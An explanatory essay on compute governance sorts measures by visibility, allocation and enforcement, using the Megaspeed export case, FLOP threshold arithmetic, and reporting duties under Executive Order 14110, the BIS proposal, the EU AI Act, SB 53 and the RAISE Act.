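# Visibility, allocation and enforcement in compute governance

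## The three functions and the terms they rest on

Compute governance is the use of control over AI chips and data centres to shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. "Compute" is short for computing power, the amount of calculation used to build or run an AI system. Governments do this when they restrict chip exports, pay for public supercomputers or require developers of very large models to report to a regulator. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) offers a widely used way to sort such measures by what they let a government do. Visibility means learning who has compute and what they use it for, allocation means steering compute toward some actors or uses, and enforcement means preventing and punishing breaches of AI rules.

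The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and partner of the chip designer Nvidia, involved all three functions. US officials began investigating the company in 2024 on suspicion of passing AI chips to China. In 2025 US and Singaporean officials carried out an on-site check, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list (The Straits Times, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, 2026). On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, issued a rule requiring licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil (CyberScoop, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). A week later the department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on its trade blacklist, the Entity List (The Straits Times,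 *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026).

About two years of inquiry into where the chips had gone produced no public finding. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), BIS justified the listing by a "significant risk" of diversion and did not state that any diversion had happened. The licence rule differs in that it covers buyers in Singapore whom nobody suspects of anything. The listing cuts one company off from new US goods but does not remove the chips it already holds. Listing the company also required willingness to act as well as evidence. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note on US technology controls, recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused its inquiry and held back the listing for months while the Treasury Secretary pressed for it.

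### Chips, operations and clusters

An AI chip is a data-centre processor built for AI work. To add up stocks of different chips, analysts usually convert each chip into H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022.

The unit of compute is the operation, one arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Engineers write it FLOP, for floating-point operation. They rate chips in operations per second and training runs in total operations, and a simple product connects the two:

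total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds × share of peak speed achieved

An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in AI training. In 2023, Amazon's cloud business announced a system of 20,000 H100s, which Sastry and colleagues estimate would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. If such a system ran at 40% of its peak, it would perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, passing 10²⁵ operations in about two weeks and 10²⁶ in a little under five months.

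A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a legal duty applies. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked the order. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares these regimes and finds that all of them attach their duties to training.

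US export rules rate chips by a different number, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The multiplication offsets the speed a chip gains from working on shorter numbers. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, but its TPP is about 15,800 in both cases.

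Chips must be networked to train a large model efficiently, because they constantly exchange results. A cluster is a set of chips networked to work on one task. Sastry and colleagues note that a cluster's parts can be far apart, but that developers usually keep them in one data centre to limit communication overhead. A regulator therefore has to know about the network and memory, as well as the number of chips, to judge what a stock of chips can do.

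### Training and inference

Training is the computation that produces a model, and inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. One training run takes vastly more compute than one answer, but answers come in the billions, so inference can use more compute in total. Sastry and colleagues cite an Amazon estimate that inference made up 90% of its AI workload, and a Google figure that inference accounted for 60% of the energy it used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021.

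Those figures describe companies serving mature products to huge numbers of people. A company at the frontier of AI development may divide its chips differently, with much of its compute going to experiments that are neither the final training run nor service to customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an example company that uses 64% of its compute for research and development aimed at stronger models and 19% for serving customers. A rule that counts only the operations in the final training run would miss most of that 64%.

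Developers can also get more out of a model at inference, by having it reason for longer or by sampling many answers and keeping the best. Ansari argues that a capability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10²⁴ in one that uses much more compute at inference. If that is right, a model can stay far under a training-compute threshold and still have the capabilities that worried the threshold's drafters.

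### From chip designer to AI developer

An AI chip passes through several companies before anyone trains a model on it. A designer such as Nvidia produces the design. A foundry, most often the Taiwanese company TSMC, manufactures the chip using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Data-centre owners buy the finished chips and install them. Some owners, such as Google and Meta, use their chips to develop AI themselves. Others are compute providers, which rent chips out, usually as a cloud service. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate that business, and most AI developers depend on it.

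One or two companies dominate some stages of the supply chain. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the chips used for most AI work. In 2020, TSMC had about 90% of advanced contract chip manufacturing, and Samsung had the rest.

Renting makes compute harder to control because a developer can use a chip without possessing it. A Chinese company could lawfully rent US-designed chips in a Malaysian data centre while US rules barred it from importing the same chips. Rhodium Group describes the November 2026 rule as closing that loophole. Officials can learn who owns the hardware by tracking shipments, but they need the provider's cooperation to learn who is running computations on it.

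### What the three functions mean

Sastry and colleagues define visibility as the ability to understand how actors use, develop and deploy AI, and which of them matter most at the frontier. Officials can observe only who has compute and what they do with it, which serves as evidence about AI more broadly. Sastry and colleagues expect this evidence to reveal more about development than about deployment, because a single user can run a finished model on much less hardware than its training took, and can often compress it to run on even less.

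Allocation is the ability to influence the course of AI development by changing how AI capabilities are distributed among actors and projects. The paper's main examples expand access, as when governments build AI supercomputers and give academics time on them, but the term also covers restricting it. Export controls can keep chips from a rival country, and a government could buy up new chips and release them slowly to hold back the whole field.

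The paper defines enforcement twice. It first defines it as the ability to respond to violations of norms or laws related to AI. Some twenty pages later, it widens this to a regulator's capacity "to prevent or respond to violations of rules". The wider definition is more useful because several of the measures the paper lists under enforcement, such as chips that cannot be linked into large clusters, would work before anyone had broken a rule.

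With the wider wording, though, enforcement overlaps with allocation. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024), a short version for a general audience, puts limits on access to compute under both headings. The two differ in the reason for the limit. A government allocates when it decides that one use or user should have more compute than another, and enforces when it holds someone to a rule. Blacklisting Megaspeed does a little of each, because it withholds chips on the ground that the company might break the export rules or might already have done so. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and give a similar case, withholding compute from an actor that violates norms, as an example of allocation used for enforcement.

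### Where the scheme came from

The authors knew of no standard taxonomy when they wrote, and reached theirs by trial and error while trying to organise a number of compute policies. They were not the first to see hardware as a means of governing AI, and credit Tim Hwang with an early account in 2018. They took visibility and enforcement from Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who studied how communities manage shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems without ruining them. Ostrom found that in the arrangements that lasted, people monitored how much each user took and those who took too much were penalised. The monitors were often the users themselves or answered to them, which would be hard to arrange among rival AI companies and rival states.

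Allocation comes from a separate idea, differential technological development, which Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues set out in 2022. The idea is that a society can lower the risk from new technologies by changing the order in which they arrive, so that protective ones come before the dangers they guard against. For compute, this favours giving chips to people who build AI for cyberdefence, for example, ahead of people whose work would make attacks easier.

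Ansari instead sorts governance mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, which separates watching an activity from checking that a report about it is true. These categories suit a study of technical controls, but they leave out allocation, so they don't cover public supercomputers or subsidies.

### Properties of compute, and who governs it

The scheme relies on four properties of compute:

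- Compute is detectable, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres that draw a great deal of power.
- It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it.
- It is quantifiable, because anyone with access can count chips and measure their speed.
- Its supply chain is concentrated, because a few companies dominate several of the steps in making advanced chips.

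Much the same list appears in work by international bodies. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, includes quantifiability and concentration among the properties that could let states check one another's AI development. It is still unclear how far these properties hold in practice, and Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that policy instruments tend to assume technical feasibility without demonstrating it.

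Sastry and colleagues use "policymaker" for anyone with the authority to change norms, policies or behaviour. This includes lawmakers, national security officials, and decision-makers at AI companies, standard-setting bodies and coalitions of governments. A cloud company therefore governs compute in their sense when it turns away a customer whose identity it cannot verify, and so does an AI company when it limits its own research.

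The paper has 19 authors, some then at OpenAI and others at universities and research institutes, and they disagreed considerably about which of its twelve example mechanisms, if any, would be desirable. Listing a measure under one of the three headings therefore doesn't mean it should be adopted. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, who helped write the longer paper, add that "some things are better ungoverned".

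### The framework in late 2026

Current policy uses all three functions, often within a single measure. A US licensing rule of January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) determines which buyers get certain chips and requires applicants to list their remote users in China and seven other countries and territories. California's SB 53 uses training compute to identify the developers who must publish safety frameworks. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *How to pace the US frontier* that over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies have signed an open letter asking the US government to help build the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every such plan needs audited reports of how companies divide their compute. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September,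 arguing that America must stay ahead of China, according to Hsiao (2026) in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*. Some advocates of pacing agree that America must stay ahead, but argue that it can slow down if tighter chip controls slow China at the same time.

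## How to sort a compute measure by purpose, target and stage

Proposals for governing compute range from chip registries to caps on a company's research budget, and their names often give little idea of what they would do. An analyst can sort most of them by what they would change, what they act on and the stage at which they act.

### Three questions

The first step is to identify the measure's purpose, which is what it would change if it worked exactly as its designers hoped. Visibility measures aim to change what officials know, allocation measures who has compute or how they use it, and enforcement measures what happens to people who break a rule or try to.

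A measure's target is whatever it acts on directly: chips, data centres, cloud accounts, training runs or developers. Nearly every measure ultimately aims at developers, so sorting by ultimate aim would put nearly all of them in one group. Sorting by direct target is more useful because it shows whose cooperation a government needs. A rule about chips depends on chipmakers and exporters, and a rule about cloud accounts depends on the companies that rent out compute.

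The stage may be manufacture, sale, installation in a data centre, training or deployment. A measure misses hardware that has already passed the stage at which it acts, so a rule on sales doesn't affect chips a company already owns. Some measures have two stages. For example, engineers might build a limit into a chip at manufacture that takes effect only when the owner tries to train a large model. The gap between the two stages can be long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop chips with such controls, and another four years for them to spread widely enough.

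The reporting duties in Executive Order 14110, a US order that has since been revoked, all served visibility but had different targets. According to Sastry and colleagues, companies had to report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, notify the government before a frontier training run, and share the results of safety tests. The reporting threshold for clusters was 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. These duties would have produced different evidence. Officials with only the cluster reports would have known where the chips were but not who was renting them. The cloud reports would not have covered companies that trained on their own hardware.

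### The twelve example mechanisms

Sastry and colleagues give four examples of each function. The functions in the table are theirs, and the targets and stages follow from their descriptions.

| Function | Mechanism | What it would do | Target | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Estimates from public information | Analysts work out from published figures and satellite images who could train frontier models. | Data centres | Installation |
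| Visibility | Required reporting | Cloud providers and developers tell a regulator about very large uses of compute. | Cloud accounts, training runs | Training |
| Visibility | International chip registry | Chipmakers and sellers log transfers of AI chips in a ledger that auditors can check. | Chips | Manufacture, sale |
| Visibility | Privacy-preserving workload monitoring | Inspectors learn what kind of work a cluster did without seeing private code or data. | Training runs | Training, deployment |
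| Allocation | Advancing beneficial development | Governments give compute to projects in fields such as public health or cyberdefence. | Developers | Training, deployment |
| Allocation | Redistributing access | Governments reserve cheap compute for poorer countries, academics or start-ups. | Data centres, cloud accounts | Installation, training |
| Allocation | Changing the overall pace | A government limits yearly chip output, or buys new chips and releases them slowly. | Chips | Manufacture, sale |
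| Allocation | Joint AI megaproject | Countries share the cost of a large cluster, as they do for the CERN physics laboratory. | Data centres | Installation, training |
| Enforcement | Networking limits | Chips exchange data at full speed only within a fixed group. | Chips | Manufacture; takes effect at training |
| Enforcement | Remote enforcement | A chip slows down or stops if the regulator does not renew its licence. | Chips | Manufacture; takes effect at training or deployment |
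| Enforcement | Multiparty control | A risky training run starts only after several parties have signed it cryptographically. | Training runs | Training |
| Enforcement | Digital norm enforcement | Cloud providers restrict compute for customers who do not meet safety rules. | Cloud accounts | Training, deployment |

A government could record chips (visibility), ration them (allocation) or build limits into them (enforcement), so a reader can tell little about a bill's purpose from the fact that it concerns chips.

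Measures that share a function and a target can still act at different stages. Under "changing the overall pace", Sastry and colleagues describe both a quota on chip production and a government reserve that buys chips and resells them. The quota applies at manufacture and gives officials no say over who gets the chips, though higher prices would push some buyers out. The reserve applies at sale, and its operator could turn away buyers it had not vetted. That difference would matter to a legislator who wanted to slow the field without favoring particular developers.

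Three of the four enforcement mechanisms depend on changes to chips or the software that controls them, and the paper calls such technical enforcement highly speculative. The fourth, digital norm enforcement, requires much less new development because cloud companies already suspend accounts and restrict access as part of their normal business.

### Hard cases

Refusing someone a chip can be allocation or enforcement, as the Megaspeed listing showed, and export controls appear under both headings in the literature. Sastry and colleagues treat US export controls as a form of allocation they call "negative redistribution". Later they suggest that the controls are arguably, at least in part, a way to block likely rule-breakers or penalise past ones, which would make them enforcement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists them only under enforcement.

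A useful way to classify a refused chip sale is to ask what the buyer would have to do to get the chip. If the buyer can do nothing, because the rule covers everyone in its country, officials are allocating compute. If the refusal followed a breach and would end once the buyer put things right, it is a penalty. Refusals based on a prediction of misuse fall between the two. Sastry and colleagues point out that export controls target whole countries and organisations because governments cannot reliably monitor what anyone does with the chips. Officials can therefore use a country-wide ban in place of a narrower rule about use that they lack the information to enforce. A government needs proof of a breach to impose a penalty, but to allocate compute it needs a forecast of who will use it well.

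The function of a compute threshold depends on the requirements it triggers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats a threshold as an initial filter that picks out models for closer attention. Once a model's training compute passes the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, report incidents, reduce risks and secure the model. Notification and incident reports give the Commission visibility. The duty to reduce risks doesn't fit under visibility, allocation or enforcement, because it is itself a rule that has to be enforced.

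The same number could serve a different purpose. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes tamper-proof hardware that counts operations and halts a training run at a set limit. If that limit were 10²⁵ operations, the figure that now triggers paperwork in Europe would stop the run. An analyst should therefore classify a measure by what happens when the threshold is crossed, and record the threshold separately to show who is covered. Ansari's hardware taxonomy blurs this distinction by giving the EU threshold as an example of compute licensing, an enforcement mechanism, although the EU AI Act does not require a licence to train a model.

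Chips with a remote off-switch raise a different problem because one device does several jobs. In a design by the researcher James Petrie, thousands of small security blocks are spread across a chip. Each block counts down an allowance of computation, checks for a valid licence and halts the chip when the allowance runs out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* draws on this design in all three of its categories, with the counter under monitoring, the licence check under verification and the shut-off under enforcement.

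How much a regulator would learn from such a chip depends on its design. With the simplest kind of licence, the regulator learns little more than that someone wants a particular chip to keep running. It would learn far more from a chip that could also prove what computations it had performed. Even a lock that transmits nothing can lead owners to disclose information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using licences to disable undeclared AI servers, so that owners have to declare their servers if they want them to work.

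The purpose of a rule on how a company divides its compute can depend on the percentages it sets. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies might have to spend at least 70% of their compute serving outside customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving at most 5% for everything else. This would be an allocation rule that applies to developers at both training and deployment. They also describe a version that would impose a temporary pause by requiring companies to spend 100% on customers. That version amounts to a prohibition because it leaves no compute for training.

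### What other sortings bring out

Ansari gives verification its own heading, while Sastry and colleagues include it under visibility. The separate heading exposes a weakness in existing law. The EU, the US under the 2023 order, and the UK all relied on developers to report their own compute, and none had an independent technical way to check the figures.

Ansari has since sorted twenty deployment-stage measures in the same way and also considered who might cheat: the developer, the company deploying the model, its users, or someone who modifies it. Fifteen of the twenty build on technology already in commercial use, but none is rated adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. Labelling a measure by its function therefore doesn't mean that it works.

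*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) catalogues ways to stop dangerous AI work and marks which stages each would help to restrict, whether training, inference or post-training (the changes developers make to a model after its main training run). If someone has already trained a dangerous model, limits on training come too late and a government has to restrict inference instead. The catalogue also extends beyond compute to whistleblowers, the security of model files and limits on research.

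The catalogue is less helpful for sorting measures by purpose. Several entries begin "monitor or restrict", which combines measures that Sastry and colleagues would separate, and no entry gives anyone more compute. It omits measures to expand access because a plan for halting AI has little need for public supercomputers, but an official who used the catalogue as a general guide would miss a large part of current policy.

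Compute is also only one of several things a government can act on. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) sets out a grid whose columns are data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment, and whose rows are capacities such as assessment, access, verification and security. Comparing the columns in a row can suggest a better target. A regulator who wants to know whether a model can help with cyberattacks, for example, would learn more by testing the model than by counting the operations used to train it. Under compute, the grid includes providing computing resources to outsiders, which overlaps with allocation, and verifying the location of chips. It does not divide the life of a chip into manufacture, sale and installation, so it is less useful for deciding where in the supply chain to intervene.

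Al Ramiah and colleagues sort compute measures by the means they use. Technical measures change the hardware, traceability measures track chips and users, and regulatory measures set legal limits such as export controls and production quotas. For every measure, they then ask who sets the rule, what makes people comply and how anyone checks. They compare this to tax, which has a code, withholding from wages and audits. Asking who sets the rule fills the gap that thresholds expose in visibility, allocation and enforcement, none of which covers making the rule.

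Lifland sorts the November 2026 proposals for slowing AI development differently, by whether the slowdown depends on a condition, what safeguards it requires, which inputs to AI research it restricts and what auditors must verify. A flat 10% cap on research compute is unconditional, unlike a cap that begins when models reach a dangerous level of capability. Safeguards are rules about how developers build AI, such as a ban on models that reason in a form people cannot read. Lifland argues that these rules need limits on inputs to back them up. If a company lacks the required safeguards, the regulator may have to stop its large training runs, and must then be able to verify that no data centre is secretly running one.

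Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, divides the same field into input limits, safety gates that companies must clear before going further, and speed limits on how much progress they may make at a time. Only the input limits restrict compute directly, which shows that a government could slow AI in other ways. But Lifland's argument implies that safety gates need compute monitoring too. Leicht's categories separate the rules well, but not the means of enforcing them. Neither scheme distinguishes limits on selling chips from limits on how their owners use them. The question about stage helps make that distinction.

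### When one label is not enough

These schemes often classify the same measure differently. Sastry and colleagues classify multiparty control as enforcement, while Ansari classifies it as verification. Al Ramiah and colleagues list know-your-customer checks as a traceability measure and, elsewhere, as an example of enforcement. It is unclear how consistently analysts would apply any one scheme. Ansari had a second person rate seven of the twenty deployment-stage measures, and the two agreed exactly on five, but they rated how ready each measure was for use, not its category.

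Giving a measure only one label is most harmful when the label makes the measure look milder than it is. A chip registry counts as visibility, which sounds harmless, but Sastry and colleagues describe auditors using it to assign liability for chips that are unaccounted for. An official who classified the remote off-switch only as enforcement might skip the privacy review that a monitoring system would get.

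Giving a measure more labels also makes each label less informative. Every allocation rule and every penalty depends on information about who has compute, so if measures were labelled with every function they depend on, all twelve mechanisms would count as visibility and the label would not distinguish between them. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept something close to this, since they want every measure to have a rule, a means of compulsion and a check. Their approach is a good checklist for finding gaps in a plan, but it does not help tell measures apart.

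A workable compromise is to give each measure one main label, for the effect without which nobody would adopt it. A measure gets a second label only if the same device or rule produces a second effect by itself. Anything the measure merely depends on goes in a separate note. By this test, the remote off-switch is enforcement with some visibility. So is multiparty control, because the parties must learn about a training run before they can approve it. The chip reserve is allocation only, even though its operator might have to monitor how people use the reserved chips.

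Some measures still need two labels. A government may use an export control both to deny a rival chips, however the rival would use them, and to punish companies that smuggle them. If it would keep the control for either reason alone, the two labels have equal weight.

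## Requiring developers and data centre owners to report compute

A government that wants to know who has compute can start by requiring companies to report it. The rule has to specify who reports, what triggers the duty, what the report contains, when it is due, which office receives it and how it is checked. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, settled most of these points in some detail, so it is a useful comparison for the narrower laws that followed.

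### What the order required

The order (Federal Register, 2023) placed duties on two groups. The first was companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security, for instance by helping a novice make a biological weapon. The companies had to report their current and planned training, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), and how they protected the training and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

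The second group was anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large cluster, including individuals and companies that never trained a model. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power. No other part of the order would have given officials direct information about where large numbers of chips were.

Congress had passed no law on the subject, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for keeping industry ready to supply the country's defence. The Act is best known for letting the government put its own orders ahead of a supplier's other work, but the reporting duties used a less familiar power, which lets the President demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. Relying on a defence law shaped how the Commerce Department's BIS later justified its proposed permanent rule. It defended collecting safety-test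 results partly on the ground that weapons makers would build these models into their products and needed reliable ones.

The order told the Commerce Secretary to define which models and clusters were covered and to update the definitions regularly. Until then, three interim triggers applied:

- a model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations;
- a model that learned mainly from biological sequence data, such as DNA, and took more than 10²³ operations;
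- a cluster in a single data centre, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second.

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, because a small specialised model can be dangerous even if it is trained with little compute. About 37 H100s could reach the threshold in three months, which is within reach of a university laboratory.

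### What officials actually collected

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose the duties. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop the models in question. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that the companies had committed to a set of categories for the safety tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard. Officials may therefore have received results that they could not compare across companies.

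BIS has confirmed that it collected information through the survey, but it has not published the companies' names or answers. The Defense Production Act bars it from doing so unless the President decides that secrecy would harm national defence. In its September 2024 proposal (Federal Register, 2024), BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and said that all or virtually all models then in use had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The answers therefore probably dealt mostly with plans, security measures and tests, and covered few, if any, finished models above the threshold.

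### The quarterly rule that BIS proposed

The September 2024 proposal would have made the one-time survey quarterly. On 15 January, April, July and October, a company would email BIS to declare any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any new cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second, that it was undertaking or planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to declare would have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting. BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year across all respondents.

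The six-month look-ahead was the most valuable part because it could alert officials to a run before it began, but only if the company had planned the run by the filing date. If a developer decided on 20 April to start a 90-day run on 1 May, its first notice would be due on 15 July, about two weeks before training ended, and its answers to BIS's questions would not be due until mid-August. Such late decisions would probably have been the exception, because developers usually plan their largest runs well ahead to secure the chips.

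The BIS proposal also changed the definitions in ways that would have affected who had to report. It dropped the condition that a cluster sit in one data centre and raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in training, as two operations, which would stop a company from halving its total by counting them as one. It also required clusters to be rated "without sparsity". Sparsity is a chip feature that skips calculations involving zeros, and chipmakers quote roughly double the speed for it. An owner who used the higher figure would reach the 10²⁰ threshold with about 50,000 H100s instead of 100,000. Neither the order nor the proposal specified whether to use a chip's 16-bit speed or its faster 8-bit speed, so the threshold remained uncertain by a factor of two.

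BIS planned to return incomplete answers for correction within 14 days and to allow seven days for follow-up questions. These steps would have checked whether answers were complete, but not whether they were true. Companies may have reasons to understate their compute, yet the proposal included no inspection programme, although the Act would have allowed inspections. The draft also listed four subjects that BIS's questions had to cover: training activities, model weights, red-team results and other safety or security concerns. It did not list the location and size of clusters, even though the order required owners to report both. BIS could have added questions about them, but its draft already focused more on models than on hardware.

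The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Participation in his own order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, is voluntary. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it invites developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and uses classified tests of cyber capability to decide which models qualify. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that participation is voluntary in name only. The order concerns finished models, and the federal government no longer has a general requirement for owners to report their clusters.

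### A reportable model on an unreportable cluster

The order's two main thresholds did not match. For example, a training run of exactly 10²⁶ operations might last 90 days on H100s that each perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at peak and achieve 35% of that in practice.

90 days = 90 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds

operations per chip = 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.7 × 10²¹

chips needed = 10²⁶ ÷ (2.7 × 10²¹) ≈ 37,000

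The cluster threshold used peak speed, so this cluster would count as 37,000 × 10¹⁵ = 3.7 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, a little over a third of the threshold. Even at the chips' faster 8-bit speed, it would count as about 7.4 × 10¹⁹, still below the threshold. A slightly larger run would therefore require the developer to report the model, but the owner of the chips would not have to report the cluster.

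A cluster at the reporting threshold, running at the same 35%, would finish 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days. A developer who could wait longer could have used a smaller cluster that did not have to be reported. The cluster reporting requirement would have covered the very largest sites but missed many that could train a reportable model within a few months. To catch every cluster able to reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, the Commerce Secretary would have had to lower the threshold to roughly 3.7 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

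### The duties in force now

The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10²⁵ operations, and a simpler duty. By the same arithmetic, about 3,700 H100s would reach that threshold in 90 days. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the two weeks can start before training ends. The developer may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk.

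California's SB 53 adds a test of company size. Under the law, a "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and a "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Most of the law's duties apply only to developers that meet both thresholds. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar.

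| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | What officials receive | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS proposal, 2024 (never in force) | Developers and cluster owners | Run above 10²⁶ operations, or cluster above 10²⁰ per second | Plans, security measures, test results | Quarterly, six months ahead |
| EU AI Act | Developers | Model above 10²⁵ operations | Notification, then reports of serious incidents | Two weeks for notification |
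| SB 53 (California) | Developers | Model above 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, quarterly risk summaries, incident reports | 15 days for incidents, 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Developers | Model above 10²⁶ operations, with a revenue test for large developers | Safety framework, incident reports | 72 hours for incidents |

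The three laws use compute to decide which companies they cover, but little of what those companies report is about compute. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that SB 53 and RAISE bind only model developers. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have placed duties on compute providers, but it never became law. California officials can now learn how a company assesses the risk that its model will help someone build a weapon without learning which data centre trained the model.

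Better reports from developers would not fill the gap either. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Even if all of them reported every chip, officials would probably miss most of the total. Other companies hold the rest, and many of them fall outside all three laws because they do not train frontier models.

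Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend SB 53's focus as deliberate. They argue that the law is meant to generate evidence about risks while legislators still know too little to write detailed rules, and that it leaves companies to design their own safety practices. On that view, the location of chips is irrelevant. The law is weaker on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and relies on news reports, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* worries that the quarterly risk summaries could become a formality that teaches officials little.

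The federal government is moving towards outside checks on AI developers, at least on safety. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also describe three serious bills that are before Congress but have not passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

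A drawback of the revenue test is that a start-up can raise billions and train a very large model before it sells anything, and under SB 53 it would escape most of the duties. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would go further. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that a company would need more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer at all. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July version of the FRONTIER Act, one of the three bills, welcomed that its basic duties applied to anyone who trained past the compute line, whatever their revenue. That is the better design for a reporting rule, because reporting costs little compared with a training run of that size, and officials are least likely to know already about a new company with no sales.

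### How a count goes wrong

The order covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, whereas the BIS proposal covered any training run above that figure. Suppose a developer trains a model for 6 × 10²⁵ operations, saves it, and resumes a month later for another 6 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so the model meets the order's test. Under the proposal, the developer could argue that these were two runs, each below the threshold. BIS might have answered that its definition of a training run, any process by which a model learns from data, covered both halves, but the wording leaves room for dispute. The EU avoids the problem by counting cumulative compute.

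Owners can also split clusters. The order's threshold counted only machines in one data centre, so two sites with 60,000 H100s each would both have fallen below it. BIS could have counted them together by dropping that condition, if fast enough links joined the two sites.

Most definitions of training include pre-training, the main run, and the fine-tuning that follows. They are less clear about data preparation. A developer can have a large model write millions of worked solutions and then train a smaller model on them, a technique called distillation. The smaller model picks up much of the larger one's ability, but the developer may report only the compute used for the smaller model's own learning. Under the BIS definition, the compute used to write the solutions would probably not count, because the smaller model was not learning while the larger one wrote them.

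Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training compute when EU legislators drafted the AI Act. At that time, a company that counted only pre-training would have understated its total by a tenth at most. Developers now use a lot of compute in later stages, particularly for reinforcement learning that trains models to reason through problems. SB 53 and the BIS proposal both count reinforcement learning, so a careful company would include it. An official who checked the company's figure against pre-training compute alone would have trouble telling an honest total from an understated one.

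A fixed compute threshold can become outdated by covering too many models or too few. It will cover too many if companies keep spending more on training. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that regulators must either handle a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time.

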